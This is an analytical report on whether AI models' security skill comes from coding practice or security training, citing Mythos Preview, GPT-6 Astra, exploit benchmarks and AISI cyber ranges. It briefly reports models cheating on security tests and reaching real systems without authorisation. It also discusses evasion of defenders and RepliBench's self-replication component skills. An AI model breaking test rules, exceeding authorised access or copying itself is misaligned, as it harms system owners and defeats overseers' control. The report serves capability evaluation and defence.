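Surge AI has tested whether office training and coding training each improve coding, but Mehta and colleagues tested nothing outside coding, so we still don't know whether their 1,700 tasks would also have made the model better at expense claims or contract reviews. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this, in which researchers train an agent in one text-based environment at a time and test it in all the others. Repeating this with software and office work, using the same model and the same number of rollouts, would show directly how much of the gap coding practice creates.

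### What mathematics and computer use suggest

Comparing software with two other skills can help separate the explanations without a new experiment. Mathematics is easy to check but has far fewer paying customers than software. Computer use is in demand, and a program can often check the result, but models have been slow to learn it.

METR found that AI models were about level in mathematics and software in mid-2025, and models have since nearly reached the maximum score on some of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Mathematics has a smaller market than software, so fast progress does not require a large market. This suggests that commercial demand is not the main cause of software's lead. Developers did choose to train models on mathematics, but checkable answers made that easier to do.

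The volume of public code doesn't explain the progress in mathematics either, unless coding skill carries over. SWE-RL's gain of 2.8 points suggests it carries over only a little, while training directly on mathematics raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 71.0%. But pretraining data also includes a lot of mathematics. The comparison is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning is a cause of fast progress, but it doesn't show that it would work as well on a subject that is less common in pretraining data.

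Computer use is as digital as programming, but it lags by about two years. This shows that neither being digital nor being in commercial demand is enough for a skill to keep up with software. The lag also counts against the simplest version of the reinforcement-learning explanation, in which any skill that can be checked automatically should advance quickly.

A more careful version of the reinforcement learning explanation still fits the lag in website tasks. Websites are harder to copy and reset than code repositories, and pretraining on text does little to teach a model where to click. The model would have had few early successes to reinforce, so training on these tasks would have been slow at first even with a perfect verifier.

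The timing fits less well with reinforcement learning on code as the main cause. This training expanded rapidly from late 2024, so if it had created the gap between software and computer use, the gap should have widened. But the ratio between the software and computer-use horizons was about the same in mid-2026 as a year earlier, according to the rough estimate for mid-2026.

The gap may therefore largely predate this training and come from pretraining. Developers also trained models on computer use during the same period, which could have raised both skills at a similar pace. Some coding skill also carries over to computer use, because agents often complete desktop tasks by writing code instead of clicking. The estimate for 2026 is too rough to rule out a moderate widening of the gap, but it provides no evidence that coding practice has widened it.

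## Does security skill come from coding practice or from security training?

Coding practice seems most likely to carry over to security, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work as fixing a bug. If coding practice alone produces security skill, any company that trains a model to program better also makes it better at attacking software, even if the company doesn't intend to. If the skill instead depends on security training, companies can choose how much of that training to provide. The leading developers have published too little about their training to settle the question, and the experiments on open models are small.

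### The same work with a different goal

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that breaks its security, and an exploit is a working way to use one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its models look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic puts a project and its source code in a container without internet access and asks the model to find a flaw. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, and runs the program to test it. It repeats this as needed, sometimes adding code that shows what the program is doing. Finally, it reports either that it found no flaw or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it.

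An agent that fixes the sympy crash from the SWE-bench example also takes nearly all of these steps, so training that rewards successful fixes rewards the steps too.

A programmer usually starts with a report that something is broken, but someone looking for vulnerabilities has to decide where to look. In Anthropic's set-up, the model does this by first rating every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. The programmer then writes a patch, while an attacker needs an exploit. Writing an exploit can require combining several flaws and knowing a lot about how the computer manages memory, which ordinary bug fixing gives little practice in.

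A flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, shows how much the search for flaws depends on reading code. Two parts of the program stored the same count in different formats. The mismatch was harmless in ordinary videos because the count stayed small, and reviewers had missed it for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without triggering the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access to the model for defence. These tools mostly try random inputs and watch for crashes, but they never tried an input that caused this one. The model found the flaw by reasoning about the code.

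### Why security work is cheap to check

Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved. Programmers can catch these errors with an instrumented build, a version of the program with extra checks that stops and prints a report when one occurs. The report is strong evidence of a real bug. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 were real. Instrumented builds are therefore more reliable than many test suites for ordinary programming, such as those in SWE-Gym.

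Capture-the-flag challenges have an even simpler check. The model has to break into a practice system to find a secret string, the flag, and a program compares its answer with the correct string. Some challenges use a fixed flag, which the organisers can get wrong and a model could have read online. Others create a new flag each time they start, so the model can only get it by solving the challenge.

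Known vulnerabilities can also supply training tasks. The CyberGym benchmark has 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a past flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. A developer could check an attempt by running it on the software before and after the repair, since it should cause a crash only before. The fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench use the same idea.

Developers can give partial credit. In one internal test, Anthropic grades crashes on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program. A training reward could use the same steps.

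A crash does not show how severe a flaw is, so Anthropic pays security professionals to review reports before it sends them to a project's maintainers. These reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports, so a model could probably take over much of this judgement. Checking a repair is harder, because the repair has to remove the flaw without changing anything users rely on.

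### What Anthropic says about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it mainly because of its security skill. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements help the model both patch and exploit vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* makes the same claim, citing the model's coding scores, which are also the best so far. Those scores are consistent with the claim, but a model trained on both coding and security would also score well on both.

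Some secondary reports go further than Anthropic did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for example, tells readers that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own sentence leaves several kinds of security training possible:

- "These capabilities" could mean only exploitation. The sentence follows two paragraphs that mostly compare how well models turn flaws into exploits, so Anthropic could have trained the model to find and patch vulnerabilities without contradicting it.
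- "Explicitly" describes Anthropic's aim. A large collection of ordinary programming tasks will include some security fixes, because maintainers fix vulnerabilities in the same way as other bugs. The model could have practised on these even if nobody had chosen them for that reason.
- The sentence may not cover pretraining. Thousands of people have published step-by-step solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, and a model that learns from public web pages has probably read many of them.

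Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a precedent for this kind of training. Its earlier models' security skill was a by-product of making them generally useful, but a small team worked specifically on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. On many security tasks, Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it succeeded more often with one attempt than Opus 4.1 did with ten. Sonnet 4.5 also differed from Opus 4.1 in other ways, so we can't credit all of this to the security team.

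Anthropic probably hadn't dropped this work six months later, but it hasn't said whether the work continued into Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists its training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". That description would fit a model trained on thousands of security tasks or on none.

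Anthropic's statement is the best direct evidence available, because the company knows what it trained the model on. But Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It had said publicly that it avoided improving its models' offensive skills, so announcing that it had trained one to write exploits would be awkward.

### The argument from the scores

Beren Millidge, who trains language models, suspects that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks, though he calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He argues that the task suits reinforcement learning because there is a huge variety of public software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. He adds that Anthropic already had the containers and tools it used for coding agents. It had also tested its models' security skill for years, and could easily have converted those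 tests into training environments.

By his reading of the scores, Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at coding, and less at most other things. In his experience, a sudden rise in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill, while a larger pretraining run produces broad but modest gains. He thinks coding practice played a smaller role by allowing the model to succeed at some security tasks in the first place.

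The scores show a large jump in only one part of security work, writing exploits. The CyberGym score, which measures how well a model can reproduce a known flaw, rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, or about 1.5 doublings when converted to time horizons as before. Success at writing exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine rose far more. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a formal version of the test with 250 trials. If we treat both counts as shares of 250, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 72%, or almost ten doublings. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the test weren't identical.

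Anthropic's crash tests show a similar pattern. Across about 7,000 entry points into public software, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

So the model improved moderately at finding flaws, which Anthropic had already trained Sonnet 4.5 to do, and dramatically at exploiting them, which Anthropic had avoided training. One possible explanation is that Anthropic has since started training models to exploit flaws. This would fit Millidge's suspicion well, but it is also what Anthropic most clearly denies in its statement.

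The other explanation is that exploitation has a threshold. An exploit needs many steps to work together, and a model that gets most of them right still scores zero. The Firefox test also makes the threshold look sharper than it is. According to the system card, almost every successful run used the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash, so a model that can exploit either one can succeed in nearly every trial. Mythos Preview could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. That is a big improvement, but it looks much less like a sudden new skill than the rise from 2 successes to 181 does.

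General ability also rose faster than usual, which makes a general cause more plausible. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single index, and found that its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before. The result is uncertain because it depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. If many of them test coding or security, the index partly measures the same jump it would need to explain. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details secret. Building better training environments could count as such an advance.

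Independent tests do not clearly favour either side. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Long attacks require planning and persistence, so the improvement on them fits Anthropic's emphasis on autonomy. But the model solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic gave it, on all ten attempts, which suggests that capture-the-flag challenges left little room for a larger improvement.

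Millidge also predicts that existing open models could reach a similar level within about a year if someone trained them on the right security tasks. If an open model reached that level while still much weaker at coding than Mythos Preview, it would be good evidence for his view. If the open models had also caught up in coding, their success would do little to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict it.

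### Training security skill up and down

OpenAI was more explicit when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, saying it had trained the model directly to identify software vulnerabilities. It didn't say how many tasks it used, or whether the model learned by reinforcement learning or by imitating examples.

Direct security training does not always produce a clear jump in scores, as GPT-5.3-Codex shows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90% compared with 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes out of 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

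OpenAI still treated the model as its first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity, because it passed the company's thresholds on all three tests, including one in a simulated network. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency.

A company can therefore train a model directly on security and see almost no change on some security tests. This weakens the argument that Mythos Preview's jump must have come from direct training, but it doesn't show that such training is useless. GPT-5.2-Codex was already near the top of CVE-Bench. OpenAI said it had trained the new model to identify flaws, but two of these tests also require exploiting them. We also don't know what security training GPT-5.2-Codex had.

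Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next model after Mythos Preview, suggests that training can separate coding skill from security skill. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" security capabilities. The Decoder reported that the model was much better at coding than Opus 4.6, while thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its security skill to be about the same. If security skill followed automatically from coding skill, it should have risen too.

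But a model can score lower because it refuses or holds back, even if it still has the skill. Without knowing how Anthropic tried to reduce these capabilities, we can't tell whether the model lost the skill or just didn't use it. And even if training can hold security skill down while coding improves, Anthropic might not have needed security training to raise it.

### Two experiments with open models

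In August 2025, researchers at Monash University and Amazon Web Services published two experiments that show what security training adds. In each, they trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to solve capture-the-flag challenges, then tested them on 323 other challenges.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) created security training data without running any challenges. Competition organisers often shut their systems down after the event, but participants publish descriptions of their solutions. The researchers collected 6,188 of these descriptions and had two copies of a language model, DeepSeek-V3, act out each solution. One copy played the contestant. The other, which had read the description, played the computer. It invented a plausible response to each command and gave a small hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept the 9,464 attempts that ended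 with the right flag and passed checks on format and realism, and used them for training.

In the other experiment, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same researchers used real systems. They used a language model to build containers for 658 challenges from an educational archive, a job that takes even an experienced person up to an hour per challenge. Two models then attempted the challenges, sometimes with a published solution as a hint, and solved 274 of them. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate, which left 486 attempts for training.

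| | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Did the commands really run? | No | Yes |
| Successful attempts used for training | 9,464 | 486 |
| Training method | Imitation | Imitation |
| Score of the 8-billion-parameter model | 13.3% → 23.2% | 13.3% → 18.9% |
| Score of the 14-billion-parameter model | 20.1% → 29.1% | 20.1% → 25.7% |
| Score of the 32-billion-parameter model | 22.0% → 33.4% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

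CTF-Dojo achieved most of the same gain for the largest model with about a twentieth of the data, perhaps because the attempts came from working systems.

Neither experiment used reinforcement learning. Both trained the model to imitate successful attempts by other models, which may have limited the gains. DeepSeek-V3, which produced all the examples for Cyber-Zero and some of those for CTF-Dojo, scored 30.3% on the same test, only slightly below the best trained models. Reinforcement learning, which CTF-Dojo names as a next step, doesn't rely on another model's examples because the model learns from its own successes.

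*Cyber-Zero* also directly tests whether coding practice helps, and the practice appears to have made models worse at security. Zhuo and colleagues gave the same security challenges to two models that other researchers had specialised for fixing software issues. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.7%, while a general model of the same size and family scored 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored zero, compared with 10.8% for its general counterpart.

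Giving the coding and general models the same security training then removed the difference between them. The larger coding model rose to 26.3% and the larger general model to 27.9%. The smaller models reached 16.7% and 16.8%, respectively. This counts against both Anthropic's account and Millidge's idea that coding skill gives a model a head start in security training.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skill does not transfer to security. But they also found that the smaller coding model had lost the ability to follow basic instructions, which they attribute to excessive specialisation. A model that can't use unfamiliar tools will fail any new kind of task, whatever it knows about code. Some general models did better on the same test than any of the security-trained ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 39.0%, dates from the period when Anthropic described its models' security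 skill as a by-product. Anthropic also reported in June 2025 that models without special security training could carry out attacks across dozens of networked computers if they had suitable tools.

Broad coding ability probably carries over to security in large models, but narrow coding practice in a small model may not. Security training also improves security skill, at least when a model starts from a low level. How much it improved Mythos Preview's skill is unknown.

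### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure the effects of coding practice and security training, researchers would need four versions of one large model that differ only in their reinforcement learning: one with none, one trained on coding tasks, one trained on security tasks, and one trained on coding tasks and then security tasks. The two explanations predict different security scores for these versions.

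| Training | If coding practice is enough | If security training does most of the work and coding gives a head start |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Coding only | High | Slightly higher |
| Security only | No higher than coding only | Moderate, because early successes are rare |
| Coding, then security | About the same as coding only | Highest by a wide margin |

The researchers would have to remove security fixes from the coding tasks, or the coding-only model would get some security training. The last version should also have the same total number of attempts as the others, since it could otherwise score higher just by training for longer. They should test finding, patching and exploiting flaws separately, because Mythos Preview improved at them by different amounts. They should also use tools that are equally unfamiliar to every version, to prevent the formatting problems that make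 the *Cyber-Zero* comparison hard to interpret.

Part of this would take little work, because Mehta and colleagues already have versions of the same model from before and after training on coding tasks. They could fill in the first two rows by running both versions on CyberGym, provided they checked the training tasks for security work.

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, and could publish coding and security scores for each one. If the security scores rose before the model saw any security tasks, coding practice would be the more likely cause. This test would not work if training mixed both kinds of task from the start, but in that case a list of the training environments would be enough to show that Mythos Preview had some direct security training.

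## How mature are security and infrastructure skills?

By December 2026, the best AI models could take over a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. But no human or AI defender was responding to the attacks, and there is much less evidence that a model could get past an active defender.

Infrastructure skill means running servers, diagnosing outages and configuring cloud systems. It requires much of the same knowledge as security, but it is harder to measure because security tests measure the ability to break into a system rather than keep one running.

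### The security time horizon

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tested Claude Mythos Preview, measures security skill with its own time horizon. As AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it gives models self-contained tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and compares their success with how long each task takes an expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

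AISI measures time horizons at an 80% success rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. METR usually reports 50% horizons, which are longer. With the average slope of METR's software curve, a 50% horizon is about five times as long as an 80% one, so 16 minutes would correspond to about 80 minutes, but AISI's tasks may have a different slope.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the security horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, involved ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

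| Estimate | Skill | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Security | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Security skill seems to be growing at about the same rate as software skill. When AISI left out any single model, its 4.7-month estimate moved to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure.

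Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend, and its tasks are too easy to measure how far above those trends the models are. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

#### The effect of the token cap

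AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without a cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable over time, but it makes models look less capable than they are.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap to 50 million tokens lengthened the best horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the February rate. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had to extrapolate beyond the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours.

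The cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the capped horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the uncapped one would double about every 3 months.

More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Easy checks therefore help in security both during training, by supplying a reward, and after training, by letting the model correct its mistakes.

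### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, while its advance in finding vulnerabilities is unclear.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index of exploitation skill. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

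Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI explains that several used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

#### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two harder benchmarks that separate the models more clearly. The paper comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models, but the makers of ExploitBench verified the results on their benchmark.

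ExploitBench tests models on 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repaired it, then tries to gain as much control as it can. Programs test for 16 separate capabilities, grouped into five tiers. The lowest tiers involve reaching and triggering the flaw, and the top tier is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make V8 run any code.

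The lower tiers require the flawed and repaired versions to behave differently. For the higher tiers, the exploit must answer a challenge several times, with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that works with only one arrangement fails. The scoring gives partial credit without a human or AI judge.

Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the same tools, although one did on two flaws with its developer's own tools. All the models could trigger the flaws, which supports Epoch AI's view that the large advance was in exploitation.

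ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in the Linux kernel, the V8 JavaScript engine and other public software. The model has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a secret string. An attempt succeeds only if the string is correct and a language model judges that the exploit used the intended flaw. The main results come from runs with some standard defences switched off.

| Result on ExploitGym's 898 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
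|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the string by any route | 36 | 226 |
| Retrieved it through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total, but some of the flaws can't give an attacker this much control. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws probably can. If 65% can, the model solved about 27% of the tasks that are possible to solve.

By the same conversion as for earlier benchmarks, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is equivalent to about four doublings of the time horizon, compared with about 1.5 on CyberGym.

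In almost a third of its captures on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview used a different flaw from the intended one. Either flaw would serve a real attacker, but a benchmark that ignored the difference would overstate how well the model exploits a given flaw. AISI found a similar problem in its own tests, where every model it monitored for cheating tried to break the rules, so a security score is reliable only if someone checks how the model got it.

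#### The unclear gain in discovery

Epoch AI knows of no public benchmark that tests finding vulnerabilities in source code and is still difficult for the best models. Such a benchmark is hard to build because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. If a model reports a flaw that isn't on the benchmark's list, an expert has to decide whether it is real.

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also searching harder, because Anthropic's programme for defenders offered up to $100 million in credits to use its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

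The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly checked their code with several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and flagged four problems that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools had.

This is good evidence that earlier tools were already strong, but weak evidence about how much better Mythos Preview is. If the other scanners had already found nearly everything, even a far better one would have found little more.

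Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw is. The curl result fits this poorly, since four of the five reports were wrong, though Epoch AI notes that the maintainers considered the number of false alarms low. Skill at exploitation probably helps, because a working exploit means no one has to check the report.

### Attacks on whole networks

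AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising multi-step attacks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, although with so few attempts the increase could be chance. It was also the first to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

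GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so the skill was not specific to Anthropic's training. AISI increasingly sees such gains as a by-product of general improvement, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

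Open models, which anyone can download and run, are several months behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short security tasks. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Long attacks may be harder for it to sustain, though AISI has few ranges and treats this comparison as weaker evidence.

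#### A hardened network

AISI then built harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results for "Zero Energy", which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not plant an attack route, so the models had to find one.

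GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model was almost three times as fast and cost less than half as much. Even $429 would pay for only about four hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

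But the range was easier than AISI had intended. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse. The network had no cloud services, although most organisations use them.

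In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result should therefore worry an ordinary company more than one with a strong security team.

#### Would defenders notice?

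Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Evading detection is a separate skill, and it has improved less. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that measures models' attack skills, describes tests it carried out with OpenAI. On short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52% at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

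In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI let models attack a copy of its own research platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' access rights.

Evasion may have improved less because it is harder to train. A program can confirm that an attack reached its target, but rewarding a model for avoiding defenders also requires realistic defenders in the training environment. Irregular's result covers only two models from one developer, so evasion could have improved in other models.

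### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

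OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. The vulnerabilities in that benchmark were already public, so Astra could have learned about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used fewer tokens, and discovered two unknown vulnerabilities during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

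Irregular's tests used 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. But neither model solved any of the elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

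That seems to conflict with OpenAI's designation, which is about hardened systems, but the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Experts also had a leading role in OpenAI's tests, which may have brought out abilities that Irregular's did not. The two systems OpenAI describes are good evidence that Astra can defeat some strong defences, but not that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires. The later Zero Energy result better matches the second condition, although that network lacked a security team.

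Models also reached real systems without authorisation in 2026.

In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for a limited group of security customers. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox.

CyberScoop reported that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, while TechCrunch reported that it prepared patches for 948 potential issues. Developing that many exploits would be a major advance, since Mythos Preview exploited only 157 flaws across all of ExploitGym. Preparing patches would mostly show skill at finding and repairing flaws, and some of the potential issues might not be real. TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue if all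 of it went to Linux.

### Running systems instead of attacking them

People who run servers do much of their work by typing commands in a terminal, so terminal benchmarks are a reasonable first measure of infrastructure skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests that the best models can do many hard terminal tasks but still fail on a large share.

Such scores depend on the token budget. AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, and performance rose by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, performance was still rising at ten times the budget typically reported in public evaluations.

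A terminal task is simpler than maintaining a live system, because an administrator has to keep the service available while other people use and change it.

#### Configuring cloud systems

Cloud configuration determines which users and programs can access which data and machines. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration errors in a copy of AISI's own platform. The test is useful evidence because the platform was a real system, although the copy held no real data.

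In one approach, an agent began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it wasn't allowed to see. It reached other users' work by combining five separate steps. One model did this for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

In another approach, a model only read the source code and reported possible problems. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. The model sometimes reported deliberate design choices as flaws or missed protections elsewhere in the code. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this approach took the most human time in the end.

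The difference between the two approaches is that the agent could test its attack on the running system, while the model reading the code could not check its work this way.

As with software vulnerabilities, an attack can prove that a configuration has an error but not that it has none. So although the exercise shows that models can help inspect cloud systems, it isn't evidence that they can safely set one up by themselves.

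#### Component skills of self-replication

A model that copied itself to other computers without permission would need infrastructure skills too. It would have to obtain money and computing power, install itself on those computers and keep its access to them. AISI tests these skills separately with a benchmark called RepliBench.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives self-replication results for the five best models in the third quarter of 2025. The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to maintain access afterwards. Several of these skills were improving, but only in simplified environments that AISI controlled.

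These results are more than a year old and predate Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Models have since improved at attacking networks, which probably helped with the weaker stages because both require working across several machines. But taking over a network once is different from keeping access for weeks while its owners update their systems and look for intruders. AISI also cautions that even a perfect score would not mean a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

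#### Diagnosing outages

Agents are probably worse at incident response, which includes restoring failed services, than at terminal tasks, though the evidence is indirect. An engineer often starts with an alarm and confusing measurements instead of a bug report. The cause may be on another machine, or in a change a colleague made an hour earlier. The mistakes agents made on OSWorld 2.0, such as missing new information and guessing instead of asking, would be damaging during an outage.

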